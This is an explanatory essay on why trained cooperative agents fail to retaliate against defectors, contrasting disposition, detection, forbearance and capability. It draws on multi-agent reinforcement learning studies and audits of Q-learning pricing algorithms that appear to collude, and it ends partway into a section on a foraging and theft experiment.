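# Why cooperative agents fail to retaliate: separating disposition from capability

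## Four explanations for a missing punishment

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions, and training shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more reward. Agents can learn to cooperate this way, and language models can also cooperate in suitable games. To test how well the cooperation holds up, researchers add a defector, a player that takes the benefits of cooperation and gives nothing back. The cooperators often fail to retaliate, and it is surprisingly hard to say why.

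Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, ran a test of this kind with six agents and one resource. A unit of the resource appears at each of 100 steps, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. When two or more claim, a fraction c of the unit is wasted and they split the rest equally. When nobody claims, the unit goes to whichever agent has collected least so far. Savcı trained a team, with no defector present, to maximise a welfare score that gives most weight to the worst-off member. The agents learned to yield, which was sensible because everyone then gets an equal share and nothing is wasted. Savcı then switched off learning, so that the team's policy was frozen, and replaced one member with a selfish agent, which took everything. Its free-ride factor (its share of the resource divided by a fair share) was 6, the highest value possible with six agents,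 at every value of c from 0.3 to 0.9.

The selfish agent had learned its behaviour by practising against the frozen team. Many experiments use a simpler intruder called a scripted defector, which the experimenter programs to be uncooperative and which does not learn. Here the two would behave the same way, because the best way to exploit a team that always yields is to claim every time. The remaining five agents could have resisted by claiming as well, but none did. If one had, the defector's income for that step would have dropped from 1 to (1 − c)/2, and the claimant's would have risen from 0 to the same amount, which is 0.35 when c is 0.3.

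### Withdrawal of cooperation and costly punishment

Retaliation here means any response to a defection that lowers the defector's payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between two players, a player can retaliate by defecting in a later round, which doesn't lower its own payoff in that round. In each round, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two players who both defect do worse than two who both cooperate.

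A player that cooperates for ten rounds against a script that always defects earns 0, and the script earns 50. If the player cooperates once and then defects, it earns 9 and the script earns 14. This switch is withdrawal of cooperation. The player stops giving the defector a benefit and usually protects itself by doing so.

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) models it as a cost to the punisher and a fine on the target. The difference from withdrawal is greatest in groups. In one of the paper's games, five players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pool, which is tripled and shared equally, so each contribution returns 0.6 to every player. If one player defects and a cooperator responds by no longer contributing, that cooperator saves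 0.4, but the defector and the three other cooperators each lose 0.6. With a fine, the defector loses 0.7, the punisher also loses 0.7, and the other cooperators lose nothing.

So failing to fine a defector and failing to withdraw cooperation need different explanations. Selfishness may be enough to explain why an agent won't pay to punish, but not why it would keep giving to a defector when doing so leaves it worse off, as Savcı's did.

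### Four explanations, four predictions

Training may have left the agents with no disposition to retaliate. A disposition is what an agent tends to do when it recognises a situation and is able to act in it. Tang and colleagues saw something close to this in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Several of the learning algorithms they tried had a way to punish, and defection was common throughout training, so the situation was familiar to the agents. They still learned no effective punishment and went on taking each other's coins. However, those agents may also have been bad at recognising a defection, so a missing disposition isn't the only possible explanation. If the disposition is missing, an agent will not retaliate even when it is told who defected, the setting is familiar and retaliation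 is profitable.

Another possibility is that the agent would retaliate but does not notice the defection (a detection failure) or cannot tell which player committed it (an attribution failure). Savcı found a detection failure in a different team, which had trained against defectors and did resist them. With six agents and c at 0.9, this team held a lone defector to a free-ride factor of about 1.2. When Savcı ran the same frozen policy in a team of 24, the factor rose to 8.8. With 48 agents, the cooperators made almost no claims for about the first 30 steps, while the defector collected whole units.

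The obvious suspect was the unfamiliar team size. Savcı tested that by keeping the proportion of defectors at one in six, and the policy then worked at least as well with 48 agents as with six. What had gone wrong was that one defector among 48 barely moves the averages that the policy computes. Savcı changed the network so that it kept the strongest single sign of defection, and added an input showing who had claimed at the previous step. The free-ride factor with 48 agents fell from 20.2 to 6.9. (Some of what remains is arithmetic. By Savcı's own approximation, a team of 48 that needed only one step to notice the defector would still leave it with more than four times its fair share, because every contested unit after that loses nine tenths of its value.)

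Attribution can fail even when detection succeeds. In the five-player pool game, suppose each player sees only its own return, which is 3 if everyone contributes and 2.4 if one player holds back. A player who receives 2.4 can tell that someone defected, but not whom to fine. If either failure is the cause, retaliation should return when the agent is given a defector label, an extra input identifying who defected, and nothing else is changed.

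An agent may also detect the defection but be confused by the rest of the situation. A learned policy can behave erratically in off-distribution situations, which are unlike those it met in training, for reasons unconnected with defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained pricing agents in pairs and then swapped the partners with learning turned off. Coordination fell by 80%, although nobody had programmed the new partners to defect, and such a drop is characteristic of confusion. If confusion explains the missing punishment, a strange but harmless partner should disrupt the agent's behaviour about as much as a defector does.

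Another explanation is forbearance, where the agent could retaliate but would lose more than it gained. Tang and colleagues built an agent that works this way. It begins by punishing every defection it identifies and tracks whether defections become rarer. Its probability of punishing is one minus the share of past periods in which punishment did not work, so three failures in four periods reduce it to 0.25. Against a script that always defects, the agent punishes less and less often, while a version without this adjustment keeps punishing to no effect. An observer who saw only the later periods could easily mistake the adjusting agent for one that never punishes defection.

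Forbearance predicts that retaliation will return, without a label or retraining, when it requires less sacrifice or becomes more useful. This is awkward to test with scripted defectors, because a script that does not learn cannot be deterred, which removes one of the main reasons to punish. In Savcı's game, when c is 1, contesting a claim destroys the unit and earns the contester nothing, so it is pointless against a script. Yet simple hand-written rules that answered claims with claims held *learning* defectors to exactly a fair share. Whether punishment benefits the punisher therefore depends on the defector's future behaviour as well as on what the punisher gives up, and the foraging experiments in "Foragers that tolerate theft" make it possible to calculate this.

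Forbearance looks unlikely in the team that let a defector take everything, at least if one counts only the cooperators' own income, because a cooperator that claimed would have gained at every level of waste in the experiment. The other three explanations remain possible. Each agent's inputs included everyone's past rate of claiming, so the evidence of defection was available, but the policy may not have learned to use it. More than one explanation can also be true at once. An agent that fails to detect defection may also turn out, once it is given a label, to have no disposition to punish, so the order in which an experimenter runs the controls matters.

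### Responses that training never tested

That team had trained without a defector, which alone could explain much of its failure to retaliate. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using the rewards that follow an agent's actions in the situations it reaches. Early in training, when agents act almost at random, they all make a few uncooperative moves, but these soon stop. If nobody defects after that, the agents are never rewarded or penalized for how they respond to a persistent defector. The network will still respond in some way when it meets one, but that response is a by-product of what it learned about other situations.

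*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Since nobody does, no player sees evidence against a false belief.

Two agents, A and B, play a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the whole match treated as one play of the game. A expects B to answer a single defection by defecting forever. Defecting would then bring A 5 once and at most 1 per round afterwards, while cooperating brings 3 every round, so A cooperates. B would actually cooperate whatever A did, so A could get 5 every round by defecting. Because A never defects, A never learns this, and B's passivity never lowers B's payoff. Their cooperation is therefore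 stable, even though it rests on a threat that doesn't exist. An experimenter discovers B's passivity only after replacing A with a scripted defector and seeing B continue to cooperate.

Experience doesn't always correct these false beliefs, which Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call "superstitions" in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A superstition that leads someone to try a bad policy tends to correct itself, because the person sees the bad results. A superstition that stops someone from trying a good policy produces no results to correct it, so it can last indefinitely unless the players experiment enough. Simple learning agents hold no explicit beliefs, but Fudenberg and Levine note that models of reinforcement learning, in which players track only the reward of each action, can have very similar properties.

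They also note that patient players try enough deviations to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from normal play, but that false beliefs about play two or more steps away can persist. A scripted defector takes the game at least that far, because it defects and then defects again whether or not the other agent retaliates. Occasional random moves in training will seldom produce this sequence, so even an agent that explored a fair amount may have no practised response to it.

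Some evidence from trained agents also supports this explanation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference (2026)* reports that agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after training against a mix of learners and fixed strategies. Agents that trained only against one other learner had no incentive to develop a general way of adapting to co-players, and they ended up defecting on each other. The result is therefore evidence about how agents learn to respond flexibly, but not direct evidence about cooperators that fail to punish.

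### Capability as a conditional

None of this settles whether B *could* retaliate. A capability is what an agent can do when it has sufficient reason to, whether or not it normally does. Harding and Sharadin propose a similar definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use scare quotes to avoid assuming that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to do something when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing that thing.

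They test this by checking whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The test carries over to punishment fairly naturally. If a different player defects, the punishment should move to that player, but changing the players' colours should not affect it.

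Harding and Sharadin's procedure then discards the cases in which the model did not try and looks at how often it succeeded in the rest. An agent that never punishes leaves no cases to count. They advise caution about models that try only in a narrow range of cases, and they leave open how to test for trying in agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Their account still explains why the absence of punishment is weak evidence of inability. They argue that training on human ratings makes a language model far less likely to attempt hate speech but mostly leaves the underlying ability intact, and that a little further training or a clever prompt can bring it out again. A model trained to be agreeable might likewise keep its ability to retaliate.

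To learn anything about capability, then, an experimenter needs a positive control, a condition in which the agent should retaliate if it can. The agent must have sufficient reason to retaliate in that condition, and it is unclear what that means for a program without human-like motives. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities treats them as something only agents have, while objects such as a glass have dispositions; trained policies don't fit clearly into either category.) *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical approach. It identifies a capability by how behaviour varies with task difficulty, and a propensity, which is close to what disposition means here, by how behaviour varies with incentives. The experimenter holds the system fixed and varies difficulty and incentives separately. If retaliation appears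 as the defection becomes easier to see, the agent was probably failing to detect it. If retaliation appears as the incentive grows, forbearance is the more likely explanation.

It is still unclear what counts as an incentive for a given agent, and the obvious candidates all have drawbacks. One is reward, but a frozen policy reacts only to what it observes. Savcı's agents did not observe c, so lowering the waste for a frozen team would make retaliation more profitable without giving the agents any sign of it. For language models, another candidate is an instruction, such as telling the model to stop cooperating with anyone who defected in the last round. This tests whether the model can carry out the response, but the experimenter has then made the decision for it, and that decision may have been the interesting part.

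The last candidate is further training with a reward for retaliating, but this may create the ability it was supposed to uncover. Savcı trained agents with the same welfare objective alongside defectors. The worst free-ride factor was then 1.60 instead of 6 at c = 0.3, but still 4.76 at c = 0.9. So agents with this objective can learn to resist, at least where resisting returns a decent share. However, the training took 7,200 updates of the cooperators' policy, more than twice the 3,000 that Savcı used for ordinary training with defectors, so it is poor evidence that the original team already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the amount of further training as a rough measure of how hard a capability is to bring out, and resistance after a few dozen updates would have been much stronger evidence of an existing ability.

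### The retaliation contrast

All of these tests need a measure of retaliation, and the obvious one, how often the agent punishes the defector, can be badly wrong. The retaliation contrast corrects it by subtracting what the agent would have done anyway:

retaliation contrast = P(retaliation | defection) − P(retaliation | matched history without defection)

Suppose an agent punishes at random on 30% of steps. It punishes about 60 times in 200 trials with a defection, which makes it look moderately vengeful, but it also punishes about 60 times in 200 matched trials without one, so the contrast is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. A second agent punishes 24 times in 200 trials with a defection and 4 times in 200 without one, so its contrast is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. The random agent has the higher raw punishment rate, but only the second agent responds to defection. Even with 200 trials of each kind, chance alone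 can move the random agent's measured contrast to about 0.09 in either direction.

Some studies have found agents like the random one, including extreme cases. Tang and colleagues tested a method that gives agents a bonus for punishing, and in the Coin Game both agents ended up punishing every action. One of Savcı's teams learned to claim at every step, whether or not a defector was present. With a defector, this looked like firm resistance because it held the defector to exactly a fair share. With no defector, the team claimed just as much and, at c = 0.9, destroyed 90% of the resource. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that pricing agents that cut their prices after a rival's cut, as punishers would, respond in much the same way when the rival raises its price.

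The hard part is matching the cases being compared. In a simulation, the experimenter can save the state of the game just before a defection and run it forward twice, once with the defection and once without. With a language model, the experimenter can change one move in the record of play. Long exploitation is harder to match because it also leaves the victim poorer, and a policy may respond to being poor. The comparison agent should have suffered the same losses from a cause that is no one's fault, such as bad luck. If attribution is in question, the experimenter should also record whom the agent punished, since an agent that punishes everyone after a defection will also score well above zero.

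## Pricing algorithms that seem to punish price cuts

Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake and see a disposition to punish in agents that lack one. The best-known possible example comes from economics, in a setting where cooperators are sellers who keep their prices high and a defector is a seller who undercuts them. Competition authorities worry about this kind of cooperation because customers lose from it. In 2020 four economists reported that simple learning algorithms reached high prices and defended them by punishing price cuts. This claim is unusually easy to check because the algorithms are small enough for a researcher to read off what they would do in every possible situation.

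### The forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers. In each period, the sellers simultaneously choose from 15 prices ranging from 1.43 to 1.97. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and the cheaper product attracts more customers. If each seller maximized its profit for a single period given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the Nash price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93.

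The sellers use Q-learning. Each one remembers only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For every state and every price it could charge next, it keeps an estimate of the profit that would follow, with each later period counting 5% less than the one before. That makes a table of 3,375 entries. After each period the seller updates the one entry it has just used:

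new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (this period's profit + 0.95 × best entry in the new state)

The sellers choose prices at random at first, then increasingly charge whichever price has the highest entry. Training stops when the price with the highest entry in each state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. High prices alone don't show collusion, because the sellers may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. So Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and then let it follow its own table again. The other seller, which followed its own table throughout, cut its price in the next period, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods.

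The price cut left the cheater worse off in more than 95% of cases. Suppose both sellers are charging 1.78, a price they often settled on. Under the experiment's demand formula, each earns about 0.32 per period. The best one-period cut, to about 1.6, raises the cheater's profit to about 0.35. The rival then drops its price to about 1.54 on average, and the cheater earns about 0.25 if it charges the same. One period of price war therefore costs the cheater more than twice what it gained from the cut.

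This is retaliation in the sense used here, since the response lowers the defector's payoff. But the sellers might have responded the same way to any disturbance, in which case they have no specific disposition to punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had two reasons to think the sellers do have this disposition. After a small cut, both sellers went below the price the experimenter had imposed, which seemed odd if they were just returning to a stable price. Harsher punishments also had a 76% correlation with higher profits across the learning settings the researchers tried.

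The algorithms' starting values and early training could also explain both observations. After a forced cut to 1.51, rivals that had been charging 1.66 cut their prices by about 9% and those that had been charging 1.93 cut theirs by about 19%, so all of them ended up between 1.51 and 1.56. The cheater, which had been charging 1.78, charged between 1.55 and 1.58 in the following period, whether the experimenter had forced it down to 1.43 or only to 1.74. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculated that 1.58 is the most profitable price against a rival that chooses at random. The initial table assumes such a rival, so a seller that had learned nothing would charge 1.58 in every state. Training overwrites these entries, but in rarely visited states much of the experience comes from the early periods, when the rival was choosing at random.

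Both sellers could therefore fall to around 1.55 whenever anything moved them off their usual prices, even if they had learned nothing about punishment. That would explain the extra drop after a small cut. It would also explain the correlation, because sellers that start at a higher price fall further to reach the same level. The figures are averages over very different tables, so they make this explanation plausible but don't prove it. A more direct test is to disturb the sellers with something other than a defection.

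### Price rises set off price wars too

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced a seller to raise its price and found that aggressive price wars followed price rises as well as price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of sellers, training each pair for two million periods and then freezing it. The original result held up. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices returned to their earlier pattern, in under five periods on average.

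They then forced one seller up to the monopoly price of 1.93 for one period. This raises the profit of a rival charging 1.78 from about 0.32 to about 0.40. Yet the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Undercutting for profit doesn't seem to explain this, since the most profitable price against a seller who stayed at 1.93 would be about 1.66.

The retaliation contrast here depends heavily on the comparison. The rival cut its price after 99% of forced cuts. Two sellers resting at constant prices keep them there if undisturbed, so the contrast with an undisturbed history is close to 1. But the rival also cut its price after 94% of forced price *rises*, so the contrast with a forced rise is only 0.99 − 0.94 = 0.05. Showing that an agent reacts to defection, and not just to any disturbance, therefore requires a comparison with a harmless disturbance.

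The price-rise test counts against a disposition to punish undercutting specifically, but the sellers might still be enforcing one particular pair of prices. The rule "charge 1.78 if we both did so last time, and otherwise charge 1.47" responds to price rises as well as to cuts, and two patient sellers who follow it have no reason to deviate. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing price rises can be part of an equilibrium, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a trigger rule may legitimately react to any departure from the agreed prices.

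Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the sellers would cheat. Each of the 2,048 sellers played against a scripted rival that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, and then charged the Nash price forever. Every match began with both sides at the cooperative price, because from a random state the opening price would usually have triggered the switch to the Nash price immediately. Even then, 1,577 sellers (77%) undercut the script within four periods.

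This test does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. A frozen seller with one period of memory sees the same prices whether its rival is about to punish or will never react, so it has to make the same opening move against both. The test does show that most of the sellers could not keep up a high-price arrangement that a rival was ready to maintain. They also did badly with other partners. On a collusion index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, the sellers averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.155 against nine scripted rivals. Even against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, they scored only 0.22.

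Another check is weaker evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each seller's response to its rival's last price with the response that would maximise profit in a single period, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.18. But a seller that punishes price cuts doesn't need to follow the profit-maximising response, because punishing means giving up some profit now for the sake of later periods.

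### Why prices return

The other half of the original evidence was that prices recovered, and the small size of the tables makes this easier to analyze. Once the sellers stop learning and no longer choose at random, each state leads to exactly one next state. Since there are only 225 states, prices must eventually settle at a fixed pair or repeat in a cycle. Either pattern is called an attractor, and the states that lead to it are its basin.

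In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that every starting point in the table led to the same attractor. Prices in these pairs therefore return to it after any change, whether a cut or a rise. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. This interpretation is still in use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) treats a single resting point, reached by way of low prices, as evidence of a reward-punishment scheme.

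To measure how often prices would return by chance, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and disturbed each pair five times. Prices returned exactly to their previous levels in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for the trained pairs. Trained pairs also returned faster, in about 5 periods against 14 for random ones, and were more likely to return to high prices. Without this baseline, a return rate of 75% would have looked like strong evidence of restored cooperation, even though it is barely better than chance.

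However, sellers that do punish price cuts can also have a single attractor. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low, and both sellers follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, charging the high price if their last prices matched and the low price otherwise. If one seller undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and the high price in the one after. All four possible states lead back to high prices within two periods, but the seller that undercut is still punished. By den Boer and colleagues' figures, which use profits from Calvano's market, it earns 0.368 instead of 0.338 in the period of the cut, then 0.223 in the next. Two sellers who follow this rule are in equilibrium at the discount rate used in these experiments. The single attractor, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call their pivotal test, therefore makes the return to high prices uninformative, but it isn't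 evidence that punishment is absent.

Den Boer and colleagues also show that the full pattern (a cut, a price war, a recovery and a loss for the cheater) can come from sellers who are not deterring each other. In their example, seller A charges the high price unless it has just undercut a high-priced rival, in which case it charges the low price again. Seller B charges the low price only just after A has undercut it. If an experimenter forces A to cut, both charge the low price in the next period, then both go back up, and A has lost money. This looks just like collusion, but A never responds to a cut by B, so B could undercut in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338. In this small example, the experimenter could expose the gap in punishment by forcing B to cut as well. With 15 prices, there are many more places where such a gap could go unnoticed.

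In small games, a fair share of the algorithms that seem to punish price cuts really do. The same work contains some of the better evidence that Q-learning can produce such algorithms. In 1,000 simulations with two prices, both sellers ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of pairs, and both punished a single cut forever in another 2.4%. About 53% settled on pairs of rules that were not in equilibrium. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that the most successful algorithms in a simplified market learned win-stay, lose-shift.

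### A punisher written by hand

A table with one period of memory has room for a punishing rule, so a lack of room does not explain why the 15-price sellers don't punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules into tables of the same size. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. The second never stops punishing once it starts, using its own Nash price in the previous period as the sign that it is already punishing. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then stopped, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second punished permanently.

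So the architecture can represent a strategy that punishes price cuts but not price increases, because a rival that raises its price never falls below the threshold. The trained sellers failed to make this distinction.

None of this shows that a *trained* seller can punish. The numbers in a seller's table determine what it does, and the trained table has different numbers from the hand-written one, though both have the same number of rows and columns. The hand-written table shows only that a table of that size can encode punishment.

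Testing for a capability means giving the agent sufficient reason to use it, but it's hard to say what could count as a reason for a frozen table, which responds only to the last two prices. An experimenter can't add an instruction or incentive without changing the table. A researcher can look up the response to all 225 states, and if the table never produces a pattern of behaviour, the frozen seller can't produce it either. Disposition and capability are therefore nearly the same here, unlike in a language model, where a new prompt may bring out behaviour that the usual prompts did not.

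The hand-written rules also leave open whether training could ever find such a table. Answering that takes evidence from training itself, such as the win-stay, lose-shift pairs in the two-price game. A punishing rule is also not necessarily a good one to learn, because it can retaliate promptly and still be bad at restoring cooperation. Suppose two sellers use the forgiving rule and one accidentally cuts its price. The other would punish it in the next period, just as the first returned to the high price. The first would then respond to that low price by punishing in turn, and the two would alternate indefinitely.

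### Sellers with new partners

A seller that has learned a rule for sustaining high prices should be able to apply it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired frozen sellers from different training runs 2,000 times. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the Nash level.

One possible reason is that different pairs had settled on different prices, so two sellers that could both punish price cuts might each have responded as if the other had cheated. The researchers checked this by matching sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index was just as low, at 0.138. They conclude that high prices are a convention of the pair and not a strategy that either seller has.

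This is strong evidence against punishers that use win-stay, lose-shift, because sellers who had learned that rule on the same two prices would cooperate with each other whoever they had trained with. It is weaker evidence against unforgiving punishers. The researchers averaged the results over all 225 starting states, and a seller that never forgives would treat nearly all of them as betrayals, so two such sellers would score badly even if they had trained together. An unfamiliar partner can also disrupt a frozen policy for reasons unrelated to punishment.

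The collapse also lasts only if the sellers are frozen. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired sellers and let them go on learning, the share of the monopoly's extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% but then recovered. The sellers settled down again after tens of thousands of periods, less than a tenth of the original training time, although at a somewhat lower profit. In a real market, a change of partner might therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily, though perhaps for a long time.

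Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already re-paired frozen sellers in a version with 20 prices. On average, the sellers went back to Nash pricing, which they attribute to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted too closely to its training rival. To fix this, they let each seller see only its own last price, and high prices then carried over to new rivals. The threat of retaliation can't have kept those prices high, because a seller that can't see its rival's price can't respond to a price cut.

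Courthoud (2021) shows in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* that algorithms can learn reward-punishment patterns that don't depend on the rival's actions. He calls this self-punishment. A seller that has cut its price responds to its own cut by continuing to charge low prices, so it loses money even if its competitor doesn't react. Even in the original experiment, the seller that was forced to cut its price often lowered it again as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high.

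Another useful control is to train sellers who can't see the rival's price and then repeat the forced cut. If the price war still appears, it can't be a response to what the rival did. With ordinary sellers, an experimenter can investigate the same question by measuring how much of the cheater's loss comes from the rival's lower price and how much from the cheater's own.

### Whether undercutting pays

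Even a clumsy and indiscriminate response might keep prices high if it made undercutting unprofitable. In the simplest test of this, the audit's results match the original study's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced one-period cut lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the cheater gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, with later periods given less weight.

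But a seller that wants to exploit its rival doesn't have to cut once and then go back to its old table. It can choose every later price as well. To find the best possible plan, the researchers held one seller's table fixed. Its next price in any state is then known, so the other seller faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states. If r(s) is the price that the fixed seller charges in state s, the value V of being in that state satisfies

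V(s) = the maximum over p of [profit from p against r(s) + 0.95 × V(p, r(s))]

where p is the planner's own price and (p, r(s)) is the state that the two prices lead to. A computer can solve this exactly. The answer is the most that any strategy could earn against that rival, with all of the rival's retaliation already taken into account.

The best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the seller's learned behaviour, and 93.7% more in one case. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing the best they could, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

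That seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who concluded that there is very little scope for exploiting the algorithms after training. In about half of their sessions, both sellers were playing a best response at the prices they normally charged, and the average shortfall was only 0.2%. But the two studies measured different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old table. This gain was larger away from the usual prices, averaging just under 2%. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth 2% of total profit in every period could add up to as much as 2% / (1 − 0.95) = 40%. So a seller that would gain little from changing a single price could still gain much more from a longer plan.

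The length of training also explains part of the gap. The audit used a fixed training period, whereas the original study continued training until the tables stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, and the gain might shrink further in other settings. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that Q-learning can produce some policies that keep colluding with an opponent that responds optimally to them. The 17.5% average therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every trained seller.

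The standard is also very demanding, because a seller would have to know its rival's entire table to carry out the best plan, and no real competitor does. A seller can also be exploitable and still be disposed to retaliate, just as a person who always retaliates in a predictable way can be exploited by someone who knows the pattern. The calculation is therefore better evidence about whether punishment keeps prices up than about whether the sellers punish. If almost every seller had a better plan available, punishment probably isn't what keeps prices up. The sellers keep prices high because they never try the plans that would earn them more, which makes this a likely case of self-confirming equilibrium.

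Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that pricing algorithms can settle on high prices without learning to punish price cuts. They study Q-learning sellers that start with a table of zeros and experiment for a limited time. With some positive probability, every seller happens to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. No seller tries undercutting or learns that it is profitable, so they are locked in at that price once experimentation ends. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so luck can decide the outcome. But Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would amount to a real punishing rule, so high prices alone don't show whether the sellers have learned to punish price cuts or have never learned that undercutting is profitable.

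The audit gives some indirect support to the idea that the sellers explored too little. Adding prices spreads the same amount of experimentation over more states, so coordination should suffer. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time fixed and increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues saw a much milder effect, with sellers still capturing 70% of the monopoly's extra profit at 100 prices, though their study trained the sellers until behaviour stabilised and measured profits instead of prices.

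Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains it, and spurious if the sellers have failed to find the profitable cut. Their test relies on one-period cuts, and by that test the collusion in the original experiment counts as genuine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would call it genuine with respect to the single cut and spurious with respect to the best plan. That seems about right, and it suggests that asking whether the sellers punish price cuts is too coarse. They reliably make one kind of defection unprofitable, but there is little sign that they do so because it is a defection.

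### Sellers that use neural networks

All of these controls apply to sellers with lookup tables, in one simulated market with one demand formula. A table learns about each state separately, so what it learns at a price of 1.78 does not carry over to 1.74. A neural network generalises between similar prices, so it might learn a sensible response to cuts that were rare or absent in its training.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained 100 pairs of neural-network sellers in the same kind of market, but with a continuous range of prices. After 50,000 periods he froze the networks and forced each seller in turn to make a one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases, and in all of those the rival punished it and prices then gradually recovered.

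This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Frick kept only the runs in which the price cut was unprofitable. The forced price was the one that earned the most in the short term, so the cut could be unprofitable only if profits fell afterwards. Selecting runs this way almost guarantees a pattern that looks like punishment. Frick acknowledges the selection and says that applying the result to all runs would overstate how reliably the algorithms learn to collude. He also notes that about 20% of the excluded simulations had a punishing pattern too weak to deter the cut.

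Some of his other findings are harder to dismiss as evidence of punishment. In a run he presents as representative, prices have two resting points, one high and one close to the Nash price. After a small deviation prices return to the high point, and after a large one they go to the low point and stay there. The response therefore depends on what the deviating seller did, unlike in the tables with a single resting point. Graded punishment would look like this, although this was one run and others had only one resting point. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller kept them up for five.

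Frick also tested a different learning algorithm, which reached more than 80% of the monopoly's extra profit in only about 5,000 periods. Its sellers charged high prices unconditionally, so anyone who undercut them would have faced no retaliation. No run of the main algorithm captured more than about 60% of that profit, whether or not its sellers punished price cuts. An observer who looked only at prices and profits would therefore have picked out the wrong sellers as punishers.

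It is an open question whether the neural-network punishers would pass the rest of the audit. Frick lists rematching among the things still to try, and it would be easy to run on frozen networks. The best-response calculation is harder, because a continuous range of prices has no finite list of states to solve. A researcher could train a new seller to exploit the frozen one, but failure might only mean that the new seller hadn't learned well enough.

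## Foragers that tolerate theft

Researchers can also force agents to misbehave outside markets, as Garbus and Pollack (2023) did with agents that gather and trade food in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. These agents never let a trading partner cheat them, but most pairs let other agents steal. The experiment is small and a few years old, and some later work on food sharing addresses a different question. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), for example, is about whether simulated foragers evolve to feed their own offspring. Garbus and Pollack's experiment is still useful because it shows how the same agents respond to two kinds of cheating with the same food at stake.

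### Four traders and a campfire

The Trading Game puts four agents on a grid, with a patch of fruits in each left-hand corner and a patch of greens in each right-hand corner. Each patch grows five units of food a day. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each unit of new food it gathers. At every step, it also eats 0.1 units of each food it carries, for a reward of 0.1 if it has only one kind and 1 if it has both.

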